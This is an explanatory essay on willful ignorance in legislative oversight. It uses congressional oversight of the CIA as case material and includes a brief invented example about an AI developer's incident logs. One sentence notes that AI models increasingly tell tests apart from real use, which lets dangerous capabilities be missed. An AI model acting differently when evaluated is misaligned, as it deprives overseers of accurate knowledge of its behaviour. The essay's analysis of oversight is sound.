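# Willful ignorance in legislative oversight, and whether oversight bodies can be made to want information

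## What is willful ignorance in an overseer?

Legislative oversight is a legislature's review of what agencies or companies do. In the United States, this is mainly the work of congressional committees, whose members and staff question officials, read documents, ask for audits and sometimes compel people to testify. Willful ignorance means declining relevant information that one could easily get, because it would be unwelcome. This failing is surprising in an overseer, whose job is mostly to find things out.

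*A Perspective on Congress's Oversight Function* (Oleszek, 2004) gives the word "oversight" two meanings: supervision of those who carry out the law, and a failure to notice. The US Constitution does not mention the power to supervise, but the Supreme Court treats it as part of the power to legislate. The Court wrote in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) that Congress would be "shooting in the dark" without information.

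Most oversight concerns government agencies, but the methods in the *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide the Congressional Research Service writes for members of Congress and their staff, also apply to private companies. House rules let committees send binding demands to any person or entity in the country, including AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models.

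### The tools of oversight

Congress has five main tools. They differ in how easily the overseen party, meaning the agency or company under review, can say no.

Any member of Congress can write a letter requesting information, and the recipient is free to answer in full, in part or not at all. Even so, the Congressional Research Service calls voluntary methods such as letters, phone calls and staff meetings the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations.

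Only a committee can hold an official hearing, and the chair, who comes from the majority party, normally decides whether to hold one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), neither an ordinary member nor the ranking member, who leads the minority party on a committee, can open an official hearing or investigation. When the chair calls a hearing, the minority has a limited right to bring its own witnesses, and every member of a House committee has up to five minutes to question each witness. Witnesses often testify under oath.

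In a closed briefing, a few legislators receive information that they may not repeat. Members of Congress don't need a security clearance to see classified material, though their staff do. Members must still have a "need to know", and the executive branch claims the final say over who has one. When a committee takes evidence behind closed doors, releasing that evidence normally requires a majority vote.

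In an audit, professionals examine an agency's files. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, has a legal right to gather information from agencies, and inspectors general do similar work from inside them. Any member of Congress may ask for a GAO audit, but GAO takes up legal mandates first, then requests from congressional and committee leaders, and requests from individual members last. In 2004 GAO described its authority as covering federal money and the results of programs under existing law. GAO can therefore audit an agency's purchase of an AI system much more readily than a developer's internal safety tests.

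The subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents, has the most force. Most House chairs can issue one alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. The Congressional Research Service finds only two Senate panels whose chairs can issue one without the ranking member's consent, the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Other members cannot issue a subpoena. They can move for one, which Rapallo (2026), in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, lists among the minority's investigative powers, but a majority can vote the motion down. A statute also lets seven members of the House oversight committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, request information from an agency, which "shall" supply it. The statute does not cover companies, and courts have not settled whether members can enforce it.

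If someone defies a subpoena for a document, Congress can refer the case for prosecution. A conviction can bring up to a year in jail, but it does not necessarily produce the document. Congress can also ask a court to order compliance, and if it wins, it generally gets what it asked for. Committees prefer to ask first, because people often cooperate. But asking is not always enough because, as the Supreme Court explained in 1927, volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete".

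In some parliaments elsewhere, a minority of members can force an inquiry that the majority opposes. In many, ministers sit in the chamber and lead the majority that would have to investigate them.

### Who knows, and who tells

All of these tools exist because the overseen party knows things about its own conduct that the overseer does not. This information asymmetry is normal. For example, a developer knows how its models behaved in testing and which warnings its engineers raised, while a senator initially knows neither.

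Information dependence exists when the overseer gets most of what it knows from the party it oversees. It differs from information asymmetry, which exists when the overseen party knows more than the overseer. A committee can face a very large asymmetry with little dependence if it has independent sources that the overseen party does not control, such as auditors, inspectors or whistleblowers. Without them, the committee hears about the agency mostly from the agency itself. A member of the House Intelligence Committee whom Oleszek quotes described that position in 2004, saying, "There is nobody else to help." The member said that no outside body was providing consistent oversight of the intelligence agencies and that whistleblowing had little standing there.

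AI has some of the same features. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law. A legislator who reads a voluntary framework learns only what the company chose to include. Developers also have gaps in their own knowledge, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and testers can miss a dangerous capability.

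Asymmetry and dependence make willful ignorance easier, though neither is the same as willful ignorance. Asymmetry gives a legislator the opportunity, since she can only decline information she does not already have, and dependence lets her complain afterwards, as an excuse, that nobody told her.

### Four conditions

An overseer is willfully ignorant of something when four conditions hold together.

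1. The information exists. Somebody has recorded it, or knows it and could say it.
2. The overseer could get it cheaply, by opening a folder, sending a letter or turning up to a briefing.
3. It bears on the overseer's task.
4. The overseer declines it because having it would be unwelcome.

The first condition excludes questions that nobody can answer yet, and AI raises many of them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave society exposed. A legislator who waits for evidence that does not exist is making a judgment about risk, which may be right or wrong. She is willfully ignorant only if some of the evidence is already available and she would rather not look at it.

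The fourth condition causes most of the difficulty, because "unwelcome" covers many reasons, some of them respectable. A legislator may fear that the information would oblige her to act against an ally, or that she would let a secret slip. The definition does not require a bad motive, only that the contents of the information, or the consequences of having it, explain the refusal. Criminal law has a related doctrine, willful blindness, under which courts can treat a person who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if he had known it.

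### One offer, five explanations

In an invented case, a developer logs every incident in which one of its models did something the company had forbidden or a customer misused one. The company's lawyer writes to a Senate committee that is reviewing AI safety and offers to let staff come in next Tuesday to read the past year's logs. Six months later, nobody on the committee has read any of them.

**Willful ignorance.** The chair has publicly praised the company's safety record and built a bill around its voluntary promises. An aide has heard that the logs contain an ugly episode in March and suggests that someone go on Tuesday to read them. The chair tells her to thank the lawyer and leave it there. All four conditions hold. The aide's memo and the chair's reply would be the best evidence. Without them, one can look at what else the committee accepted from the company. If staff made time for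 a slide presentation on its safety program, lack of time does not explain why nobody read the logs.

**Refusal or deception.** Staff do go on Tuesday, but they find that the company has withdrawn the offer or removed the March entries. The committee remains ignorant, but it tried to find out. The letters would show this, as would a complete copy of the logs if one turned up later. Real cases are harder to judge because each side can blame the other for the same gap. In the mid-1980s the Senate's intelligence committee charged that William Casey, the director of the CIA, had not kept it fully informed about covert action in Central America. The agency replied that members and staff had failed to ask. According to Oleszek, Casey said, "If you don't ask the right questions, you won't get the right answers." To settle such a dispute, one needs to know what the members had already heard. Senators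 could choose to ignore an operation only if they had some inkling of it, as they may have done if they heard the outline and changed the subject.

**No power to compel.** The company makes its offer to the chair alone, and the chair lets it lapse. The ranking member wants the logs and asks for them herself, but she gets nothing and cannot issue a subpoena. She moves for one and loses the vote. Most of the evidence for this explanation is in the committee's rules and the roll call. The rest is in what else she tried, since she could still write letters, question the company's witnesses or ask GAO what it is able to examine. The case also shows that willful ignorance sometimes has to be judged member by member rather than for the committee as a whole. Some of the members who voted no may not have wanted to know what the logs contained, but the ranking member did and could not find out. In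 most Senate committees, a ranking member can also obstruct the chair by withholding consent to a subpoena the chair wants.

**No time or expertise.** The logs run to 40,000 entries in engineers' shorthand, and the committee has two aides for the whole industry. In this case the information is hard to extract, whatever the lawyer's letter implied. The Congressional Research Service lists member and staff time among the scarce resources that determine which inquiries go ahead. One useful test is to make the information easier to get. The company might offer a two-page summary, or a university might offer an engineer to read the logs for the committee, as the law on hiring consultants would allow. A committee that was merely short of time has good reason to accept. If it turns down the summary as well, lack of time no longer explains much. Some members may simply be indifferent. Oleszek writes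 that many see oversight as "tedious, thankless, and time-consuming". A member who skips the logs because they look dull, but would not mind hearing what is in them, is neglecting her work without being willfully ignorant.

**Another body is already looking.** The committee knows that a federal testing office is reading the same logs and will report in the spring, so it waits for the report. No legislature can read everything, so dividing the work is sensible. So is fire-alarm oversight, in which the overseer waits for outsiders to complain before looking. Evidence for this explanation would be a named body with access to the logs and a date for its report, and later some sign that the committee read the report.

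This last explanation doesn't apply when the overseer leaves the scrutiny to the party being overseen, because that isn't a division of labor. Before Congress set up its permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, it generally trusted the intelligence agencies more or less to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate committees that dealt with the CIA for much of the 1950s and 1960s, argued in 1956 that "we must take some matters on faith" about the agency. But he also said he doubted closer scrutiny would yield much in savings or better intelligence. If he meant it, he deferred to the agency because he expected little from looking, and the fourth condition fails. It may well have been bad oversight all the same, and critics later called the committees' attitude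 "benign neglect".

### Why motive is hard to prove

From outside, all five stories begin the same way, with a set of logs that nobody read. Willful ignorance differs from the others in the person's motive, and the person has a strong incentive to claim a different one. In Congress, lack of time and concern for secrecy are always plausible explanations. Motives can also be mixed, as when a chair is overworked and relieved to have no time for the logs.

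When overseers don't ask a question, there is usually no record of it, and many of the questions they do ask go unrecorded too. Oleszek warns that it is hard to measure how much oversight Congress does because so much of it happens through calls and informal briefings, so a lack of hearings doesn't necessarily mean a lack of oversight. He is similarly cautious about the early decades of the CIA. Members of Congress from that time described doing almost nothing, but later scholarship suggests that they may have done more than their remarks imply.

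A claim of willful ignorance therefore needs recorded acts, such as a refused offer, a vote or a statement. Some are better evidence than others. A written refusal shows that the information was available and that the overseer declined it, and sometimes it gives a reason. A vote against a subpoena shows who opposed it, but members vote that way for many reasons, including party loyalty and a sincere belief that the demand is harassment. Relying on such records will miss the legislators who kept quiet, so it probably understates how common the behavior is. The alternative is to infer a motive from silence, which is consistent with all five explanations.

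Statements against the speaker's own interest are the strongest evidence, because a legislator gains little by inventing one. The clearest example Oleszek reports is from Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who sat on two of the panels that dealt with defense and the CIA. He told the Senate in April 1956 that CIA officials were not reluctant to talk, and that the obstacle was "our reluctance, if you will, to seek information and knowledge" on subjects about which he personally "would rather not have" any. His statement covers nearly the whole definition: officials were willing to tell him, the subject fell within his committees' work, and he did not want to hear it.

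## Do legislators really turn down information they could have?

Some legislators do. At least two US senators who helped oversee the CIA reportedly said they would rather not hear what its officials were willing to tell them. Such statements are rare, and it is harder to tell whether most other cases meet all four conditions: the information exists, the overseer could easily get it, it bears on the task, and the overseer declines it because it would be unwelcome. Votes usually don't settle whether the last condition is met. Some legislators who knew very little had tried to learn more and failed.

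Intelligence oversight is a good place to look for legislators turning down information, because secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing problems. Loch Johnson (2003), in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, notes that few interest groups follow the intelligence agencies and that reporters have trouble covering them. If legislators don't ask about something, it is likely to stay secret.

### What Saltonstall said in full

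On 9 April 1956 the Senate discussed a proposal by Mike Mansfield, a first-term Democrat from Montana, for a joint House-Senate committee to watch the CIA. Four small subcommittees then did that work, one under the armed services committee and one under the appropriations committee of each chamber. Leverett Saltonstall, a Republican who sat on both of those Senate committees and had chaired Armed Services until the year before, thought the arrangement was adequate.

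Mansfield asked Saltonstall how often the subcommittees met with the CIA. According to the Congressional Record (1956), Saltonstall answered that they met at least twice a year in Armed Services and at least once a year in Appropriations, though he was speaking only of the last year or so. He added that the CIA's director and the previous director had both said they were ready to answer any question at any time. He said the difficulty with asking was that "we might obtain information which I personally would rather not have", unless it was essential for him as a member of Congress. Mansfield replied that this answer told the whole story.

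Saltonstall then made his better-known remark about "our reluctance" to seek information. It also contains an exception. He would rather not have such knowledge "unless I believed it to be my responsibility to have it", he said, "because it might involve the lives of American citizens". *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers*, L. Britt Snider's study of how the CIA has shared intelligence with Congress, quotes the remark but stops before the exception.

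The exception allows a more favorable reading of Saltonstall, in which he thought he should leave alone the secrets that had nothing to do with his job. That is a sensible rule for anybody with access to secrets. If that is what he meant, the third condition is not met, because the information he avoided was not relevant to his task.

But Saltonstall could hardly tell whether an operation was his responsibility until he had heard something about it. He also belonged to the two Senate committees that were supposed to follow the CIA, so its operations seem to have been his business as much as any senator's. Wayne Morse of Oregon, who sat on the Foreign Relations Committee, asked whether Saltonstall had ever told that committee what he had learned. Saltonstall said it had never asked him. William Langer of North Dakota, another member of the committee, said that he and his colleagues saw CIA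 officials very rarely, and only when they "practically invite them to attend".

Saltonstall's words about American lives are also ambiguous. He may have meant that a threat to lives would make it his duty to know, or that he did not want to know a secret that could get people killed if it slipped out. That fear is a respectable reason for refusing information, but it still makes the information unwelcome, so it satisfies the fourth condition.

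I think the charge is mostly right, though it is milder than the shortened quotation suggests. Saltonstall told the Senate that, as far as he knew, nobody had concealed anything from him, and that he had learned about the CIA's activities "to the extent that I believe it is wise for me to be informed", a limit he set himself. Morse objected to this, saying that the CIA's employees were unelected and many of them very young, and that he could think of no government secret that they should know but the people's representatives should not.

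### The vote against a joint committee

Two days later the Senate rejected Mansfield's proposal by 59 votes to 27. The vote fits the four conditions for willful ignorance badly. Senators were deciding who should receive information in the future, not responding to an offer of a particular piece of information. They also had several reasons to leave things as they were.

One reason for opposing a joint committee was a fear of leaks. Richard Russell, the chairman of Armed Services, complained that what senators heard in closed session generally reached the press, according to Time's *Cloak & Naggers*. The executive branch also opposed the committee. The National Security Council, the president's forum for defense and foreign policy, had decided in February to oppose it on the grounds that it was unnecessary, would clash with other committees over jurisdiction, would raise security problems,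 and might interfere with the conduct of foreign relations, according to the CIA's *Mansfield Resolution*, a set of notes on the episode. Today in Civil Liberties History's *CIA Narrowly Escapes Closer Senate Oversight* adds that the Eisenhower administration lobbied hard against the bill.

The lobbying, or the opposition of senior senators, seems to have worked. Time reported that Mansfield had found 34 co-sponsors in January. Counting Mansfield, that made 35 sponsors, but only 27 senators voted for the proposal in April, so at least eight sponsors must have voted against it or not voted. They may have wanted the information but cared more about staying on good terms with Russell or the president, so their failure to support the proposal does not show that they preferred to be ignorant.

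Russell's motives can also be interpreted in more than one way. He had argued that closer scrutiny would achieve little, but Snider writes that other Senate committees also needed his approval to get a CIA briefing. When the Foreign Relations Committee wanted better access, Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, suggested letting one or two of its members sit in with Russell's subcommittee, but Russell refused.

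That is different from declining information for oneself. Russell may have liked being one of the few who knew. Snider describes how members of the CIA subcommittees could use their access to win arguments by telling colleagues they would agree if they knew the same secrets. A joint committee meant more competition for any member who enjoyed that advantage.

Supporters of a joint committee lost again in the House in 1964 and in the Senate in 1966. After the second defeat, Russell invited several of its sponsors to attend his subcommittee's meetings as a concession. One of them, J. William Fulbright, the chairman of Foreign Relations, went once or twice and then stopped, complaining that the CIA's officials "never reveal anything of significance". He had wanted the information and concluded that he would not get it there, although an attendance record alone would suggest that he was turning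 down secret briefings.

### How much did the subcommittees know?

The strongest evidence that Congress neglected the CIA in these years comes from the CIA. Snider writes that the agency's policy from the start was to give its four oversight committees any intelligence report or briefing they requested, and that they requested few. An official from the period recalled that "we practically had to beg them to hold hearings". Sometimes years passed without a hearing on the agency's budget. CIA records show eight briefings to the four committees combined in 1968. Often nobody kept a record of these meetings, and at some, reportedly, nobody asked a question.

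One should discount this somewhat, because a CIA official has an obvious interest in remembering Congress as the problem, and Snider's history draws partly on an unpublished draft by the CIA's own historians. Snider also warns that his subject is how the agency shared intelligence with Congress, not how Congress supervised the agency's operations.

The four committees also faced practical obstacles. They had nowhere to keep secret documents, so members who wanted to read an intelligence report had to visit the CIA or have someone bring it to them. A full committee and its subcommittees typically shared five to seven professional staff, not all of whom had clearance. These obstacles could support the explanation that the committees lacked time and expertise.

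But another committee in the same Congress dealt with the same obstacles. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had the only storage facility for classified information on Capitol Hill, and it received written reports on the Soviet atomic program twice a year. Walter Pforzheimer, who handled the CIA's early relations with Congress, called it "our only regular customer for many years". Evidently a committee could get a secure room if it wanted one. The comparison isn't perfect, since reports on Soviet weapons are much less awkward to receive than news of a secret operation by one's own government. Still, the lack of a safe is a poor excuse for having read so little over two decades.

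Representative Kilday, who sat on one of the subcommittees, defended them before the House Rules Committee. He said the CIA had appeared before various committees 46 times in 1959 and 1960 and had always answered his subcommittee fully and candidly. That figure, from the CIA's *Watchdog Committee Question*, comes to almost two appearances a month and is consistent with Snider's count of 23 briefings in 1958. All four committees also held hearings on how the agency had performed before the Korean War and on the U-2 spy plane that the Soviets shot down in 1960.

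Kilday was arguing against a new committee that would have taken over some of his work, so he had a reason to make the existing system sound busy. According to the same account, one member of the Rules Committee was surprised to learn that Congress had four CIA subcommittees. The number of appearances is also weak evidence of what anyone asked, and it leaves out informal contacts between staff and the agency. Oleszek considers these contacts hard to measure, as does Amy Zegart in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*.

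David Barrett, a historian at Villanova University, has done some of the research behind the more favorable view. Johnson cites him and a 1975 Senate investigation for the claim that the CIA reported most of its activities to the subcommittees at least in broad outline. But Johnson describes the reporting as "sketchy, perfunctory, and often unwanted". Barrett also criticizes congressional oversight in an article in The Columbian that discusses the CIA's interrogations under President George W. Bush. He says there is "no question" that Congress let the intelligence agencies do as they saw fit "without raising hard questions".

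These accounts are compatible. If the subcommittees heard the outline, the claim that Congress knew nothing about the early CIA is wrong. But members who had heard the outline would also have known which details to ask about, and could decide not to ask. Saltonstall seems to have been in this position, since he knew enough to say that there were subjects he preferred to avoid.

Members' interest also varied with the subject. Snider counts Mendel Rivers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, among the powerful chairmen who supported the agencies and generally saw no need for intrusive oversight. In the early 1970s, Rivers's committee asked for aerial photographs of a Soviet submarine base in Cuba. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, did not want Congress to see anything on the subject. The CIA's director showed the committee the photographs anyway, and Rivers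 told Kissinger that he would tolerate no interference with the committee's right to see intelligence. Because Rivers was so insistent about information on the Soviet Union, lack of time and general indifference to intelligence are less convincing explanations for why such committees asked so little about the CIA itself.

Trust is a better alternative explanation. According to the CIA's own history of its dealings with Congress, most of the public in the agency's early years saw an intelligence service as part of national defense. As Soviet power spread into Eastern Europe and war broke out in Korea, the agency's modest budget "got a free ride" through Congress inside much larger budgets. Members who trusted the agency for this reason were deferring to it, as Russell may have been, and did not find the information unwelcome. I suspect this describes more members in the 1950s than willful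 ignorance does.

### Stennis in 1971 and 1973

John Stennis of Mississippi, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee after Russell, met the CIA's director in November 1971, the day before a briefing to the committee. A CIA memo of the meeting, *Director's Meeting with Chairman John Stennis re 23 November 1971 Briefing* (1971), records that Stennis was worried about Senator Stuart Symington, who had been asking about intelligence budgets. The chairman of Appropriations had refused to discuss the budgets with Symington, and Stennis thought Symington might raise them on the Senate floor. Stennis said he was looking for a way to avoid the authorization process for the CIA's budget, the stage at which Congress approves a program separately from deciding to fund it.

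This is weak evidence of willful ignorance, though it looks bad. Stennis wanted to avoid a procedure that would have led more senators to examine the CIA's spending. He didn't refuse to read a document that someone had offered him. His immediate worry was what Symington might say in public, so he may have been protecting secrets that he already knew or was happy to know. Like Russell, he may have been more concerned with what his colleagues knew than with what he knew himself.

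The 1973 case is much stronger. James Schlesinger, the CIA's director that year, tried to tell Stennis about the agency's work. In Johnson's account, Stennis cut him off: "No, no, my boy, don't tell me." Stennis told him to go ahead and do it, "but I don't want to know!" A Senate history page, *Church Committee Created*, gives almost the same words.

All four conditions appear to hold. Schlesinger had the information, and Stennis only had to keep listening. Stennis chaired one of the committees responsible for the CIA, so the information clearly bore on his task. Unlike Saltonstall, he made no exception for things he might have a duty to hear. He wasn't merely bored or short of time, because he also gave the director permission to proceed without wanting to know what he was allowing.

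The two accounts disagree about what the senator turned down. Johnson says that Schlesinger was offering a full account of the CIA's operations abroad, while *Church Committee Created* says that he wanted to describe one major operation that was about to begin. "Just go ahead and do it" makes more sense as a reply to the second offer. The exchange may also have been misremembered, since the conversation was private and Johnson's reference for it is something he wrote himself in 1994, about two decades later. I still consider this the best single example, because both versions agree that the director offered and the senator refused.

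Legislators can also learn something and do nothing about it. *Church Committee Created* reports that when Fulbright heard the CIA was subverting Salvador Allende's government in Chile, he answered that he did not approve of intervening in other people's elections, "but it has been a long-continued practice". He was not willfully ignorant, and the operation still went on.

In a later case Johnson describes, the CIA sent out 12 reports from 1995 onwards warning that terrorists might attack the United States with aircraft. The recipients included overseers on both intelligence committees, but nobody in government acted to increase airport security. Some members may never have opened the reports. But with dozens of threats to consider, a member could easily have read such a warning without seeing that it mattered more than the others. Oversight requires getting information to overseers, but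 these cases suggest that this sometimes achieves little on its own.

### The House votes of 2018

Congress created its two permanent intelligence committees after investigations in the mid-1970s uncovered widespread abuses by the agencies. In 2018 the Republican majority on the House committee wanted to publish a memo, based on classified documents, alleging that the Justice Department and the FBI had abused their surveillance powers for political reasons.

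The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group that campaigns for stronger congressional oversight, describes the decisive meeting in *The Memo*, relying on the committee's transcript. According to POGO, the committee had voted at an earlier session not to let its members read the underlying documents. On the day it voted to release the memo, it also rejected a request to let the Justice Department and the FBI brief members on those documents and explain why they might contradict the memo. The FBI's director had offered to meet the members before they voted. POGO said it was "impossible to find a good faith explanation" and asked the Speaker of the House to remove from the committee the members who had voted against being able to read the documents.

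This case easily meets the first three conditions. The documents existed. According to POGO, a briefing would not have required changing the memo or prevented its release, so it would have taken the members perhaps an afternoon. The documents were also plainly relevant to a vote on publishing claims about them.

The fourth condition is harder to establish because the members had other possible reasons for turning down the information. Some may have expected the FBI to use the briefing to talk them out of criticizing it. That worry is fair with any overseen party and could justify skipping the briefing, but it doesn't explain the earlier vote, since members who distrust an agency's account have more reason to read the documents themselves. A better defense is that someone on the majority's side had presumably read the documents to write the memo, and the other members relied on that person,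 as legislators routinely do. But they then voted to stop their colleagues from checking that person's work.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress*, an essay by a former deputy staff director of the Senate's intelligence committee, argues that the House committee's chairman, Devin Nunes, thought the committee's role was to defend President Trump "irrespective of fact or merit". If that is right, some members may have been indifferent to what the documents contained rather than afraid of it, because they would have released the memo either way. Such indifference to the truth of a public accusation would be distinct from willful ignorance, and arguably worse.

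I suspect the votes included both. A member who reads a document that contradicts the memo can no longer say he published the memo in good faith, and the Justice Department was offering to point out the contradictions, so even a determined partisan had some reason to stay away. But no member is on record as giving that reason, so the case is weaker than the one against Stennis.

The charge of willful ignorance applies only to the members who voted to keep the documents closed. Those who wanted to read them ended up equally uninformed because the others outvoted them.

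### When the agency hides the information

Judging overseers by what they know can be misleading, because even those who seek information may not get it. Government Executive's 2014 commentary *Congress Still Has No Idea How Much the NSA Spies on Americans* uses Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon as its main example because nobody doubts that he looks for information. Wyden joined the Senate's intelligence committee in 2001, but he learned from the *New York Times* in 2005 that the government was wiretapping people without warrants. Six months later, he learned from *USA Today* that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting the phone records of tens of millions of Americans.

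After Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked details of that phone program, Wyden turned to Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that the NSA cites as one of its main legal authorities for gathering intelligence overseas. He wanted to know what surveillance it allowed in practice and how much of it caught Americans. When *Wired* asked him about it, he answered, "I'm not sure we're at the bottom or close to it."

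This case does not meet the second condition. The information existed and bore directly on Wyden's work, but he could not get it easily, and in the first two instances he did not know there was anything to ask for. The commentary does not describe his ignorance as willful, and it would be unfair to do so.

The case also makes it harder to judge Wyden's colleagues. Some of them may have been relieved not to know how the NSA used the executive order, but if Wyden could not find out when he wanted to, we can't tell from their ignorance whether they wanted to know. The commentary claims that Congress "has no clue", but one senator's remark is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The commentary does concede that the agencies are not entirely to blame, since there are too many issues for every legislator to master and many members defer to the president on national security.

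Sometimes officials lie. In the 1980s Congress restricted covert action against the government of Nicaragua, and staff of the National Security Council set up a secret organization to continue it anyway. Johnson writes that when rumors reached the intelligence committees, their leaders met the staff responsible, who denied that the organization existed. The leaders believed them, including Lee Hamilton, who led the House committee and is on Johnson's list of strong overseers. The truth came out in 1986 through a newspaper in the Middle East. Johnson advises later overseers to put such witnesses under oath and to double-check the rumors even then.

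The agency can also conceal information while Congress shows little curiosity. In 1959 Dulles briefed the four committees on the Soviet Union's strategic forces without telling them that most of the information came from U-2 flights over Soviet territory. They found out the next year, after the Soviets shot down a U-2. Dulles apologized and said he had kept quiet for security reasons. According to Snider, most members were understanding rather than angry.

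The members could not have turned down information about the U-2 before 1960, because Dulles had not offered it. But their lack of annoyance afterwards suggests that they had not badly wanted it, since people who do are usually annoyed to discover that someone has kept it from them for a year. They may have been pleased with a successful program, or they may have agreed that fewer people should know such things. Dulles took the episode more seriously than they did, and he later had the CIA subcommittees told about the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba several months before it took place.

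More recent members have blamed the executive branch too. Jane Harman, once the senior Democrat on the House committee, told The Columbian that the Bush administration had cut Congress out through secret briefings in the early 2000s. The former deputy staff director of the Senate committee writes in his essay that when the Senate set up the committee, everyone knew the agencies could frustrate it through delay, concealment or even deception, whatever its formal powers. The committee had a staff of about thirty, while the three agencies he considers most important, the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, employed tens of thousands of people.

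### Ostriches and other overseers

There is no reliable count of how often legislators refuse information they could have. *The Church Committee Investigation of 1975 and the Evolution of Modern Intelligence* (Johnson, 2008) does, however, sort members of Congress into four types by how they approach the job.

- "Ostriches" bury their heads in the sand and defer to the executive branch on intelligence, as most members did before 1975.
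- "Cheerleaders" see it as their job to explain the value of intelligence to the public and to support the agencies with money and encouragement.
- "Lemon-suckers" consistently find fault with what the agencies do.
- "Guardians" strike a balance.

Johnson says that a majority of members have been cheerleaders. A cheerleader may fail to criticize the agencies without avoiding information about them, and can be very well informed. Porter Goss, a former CIA officer who chaired the House committee from the late 1990s, had a reputation as an "unrelenting cheerleader" for the agencies. Johnson calls this unfair. Goss was the only leader of the committee to keep an office in its suite, he spent more time there than any chairman before him, and the committee's reports under him were often severe.

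The ostrich is the closest of Johnson's four types to a willfully ignorant overseer, but the match is loose because his types describe how members behave, and the definition of willful ignorance also requires a motive. Stennis in 1973 fits both descriptions. Russell, who defended taking some matters on faith, fits Johnson's description of an ostrich, but he may have deferred to the CIA without finding anything about it unwelcome.

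Johnson classifies members largely by his own reading of their conduct, with help from interviews. In the 2003 paper he listed the chairmen of the two intelligence committees who had shown strong leadership in oversight, whether they supported the agencies or criticized them. He counted five of nine in the Senate and four of eight in the House. So by the judgment of one experienced observer, just under half of the chairmen, who had the most power to ask questions, did not use it very actively. He had also studied how members questioned witnesses at public hearings, and found that some protected the agencies while others cross-examined witnesses in detail. But most of the committees' work happens in private, where a member who is gentle in public could be much tougher.

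The same person can also change type. Most of Johnson's examples are chairmen who became more active, several of them after a personal quarrel. Richard Shelby, who led the Senate committee, "didn't do much" at first, according to a senior staff member. Then the CIA's director failed to invite him to the ceremony renaming the agency's headquarters, and he took up oversight "with a vengeance". Barry Goldwater, another Senate chairman, was a leading critic of oversight until William Casey misled him about the CIA's operations in Nicaragua.

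Edward Boland, the first chairman of the House committee, had the same right to ask for information throughout his tenure, but in his early years he often tried to stifle aggressive oversight. Two junior members, Les Aspin and Roman Mazzoli, pushed him to act, and after his own clash with Casey over Nicaragua he became one of the most committed overseers on Johnson's list.

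## What does a legislator gain by not asking?

Edward Boland's early years as chairman suggest that a right to information isn't enough to make a legislator want it. A legislator who doesn't ask saves time for work that voters notice, and she avoids blame for knowing about a problem and failing to fix it. She gains both even when the information is free.

### Votes

Zegart interviewed more than eighty legislators, congressional staff and intelligence officials. She concluded that Congress had weakened its own oversight of intelligence, partly because strong oversight does little to help members get reelected. She compared intelligence with farming. A senator from Iowa learns about agriculture because Iowa's farmers tell him what they know and reward him for taking their side. People who care about intelligence, by contrast, live all over the country, and few organized groups speak for them.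 Of the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 4 percent dealt with foreign policy of any kind.

Secrecy reduces the reward further, because a member can't tell her constituents much about what she has done. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, called service on the intelligence committee "an act of patriotism", since it brings a member's district no new roads or bridges. Members have to read classified documents in a secure room, and one staff member estimated that fewer than half of them came in to read. This is only one person's guess, but members just had to walk to the room to get the information.

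Those who do come in may not know what to look for. Only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010 had ever worked for an intelligence agency, while a third or more of the armed services committees' members typically have military experience. Members of most committees can make up for inexperience by staying for decades. But the House still limited members of its intelligence committee to four terms when Zegart wrote, ten years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the Senate had dropped a similar limit only in 2005. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics usually took half of a member's eight years. Between 1975 and 2008, only 5 percent of the House committee's members served ten years or more, compared with 32 percent on House Armed Services.

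Zegart thinks term limits survive because they let members move on to committees that do more for their constituents. She doubts the defenders' argument that the limits stop members from growing too close to the agencies, because the armed services committees face the same danger and have no limits. Her evidence that the limits reduce expertise is better than her evidence about why they exist. The Senate eventually abolished its limit, which is hard to explain if senators valued it so highly.

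A member who learns a great deal may still be unable to use it, because the intelligence committees authorize programs but the appropriations committees fund them. In 2004 John D. Rockefeller IV, the vice chairman of the Senate's intelligence committee, revealed that his committee had twice voted, with bipartisan support, to end a secret program. The appropriators had overruled it both times. According to the *New York Times*, the program was a satellite whose cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and which could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather. The appropriators had little time to study such programs. Kit Bond, a later vice chairman, said that they usually went through the whole intelligence bill in about twenty minutes.

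The 9/11 Commission recommended combining the power to oversee intelligence agencies with the power to fund them. The Senate voted 73 to 24 against giving its intelligence committee power over appropriations. Every member of the Appropriations Committee voted against the proposal except one, who also sat on the intelligence committee.

Zegart concludes that ending secrecy would probably not improve oversight much, since the value of a briefing depends on the questions members ask. Her account explains neglect better than willful ignorance, because a member who skips the reading to win votes elsewhere may not mind knowing what it says. She counts 23 hearings by the House Intelligence Committee in 2005 and 104 by Foreign Affairs, but a committee with a narrower subject would hold fewer even without neglect.

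Oversight is also more rewarding in fields other than intelligence. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) write that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, and that chairs can use this work to look good to interest groups and constituents. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. MacDonald (2023) finds that the share of one committee's non-legislative hearings spent on overseeing agencies has long been declining, so the trend depends on what one counts. A chair can only impress people who can see what she is doing, and few people can see intelligence oversight.

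### Blame

Legislators could be putting little effort into asking questions because it wins them few votes. But John Stennis reportedly interrupted a CIA director who was already talking, and to explain that, we need a reason why knowing would leave a legislator worse off.

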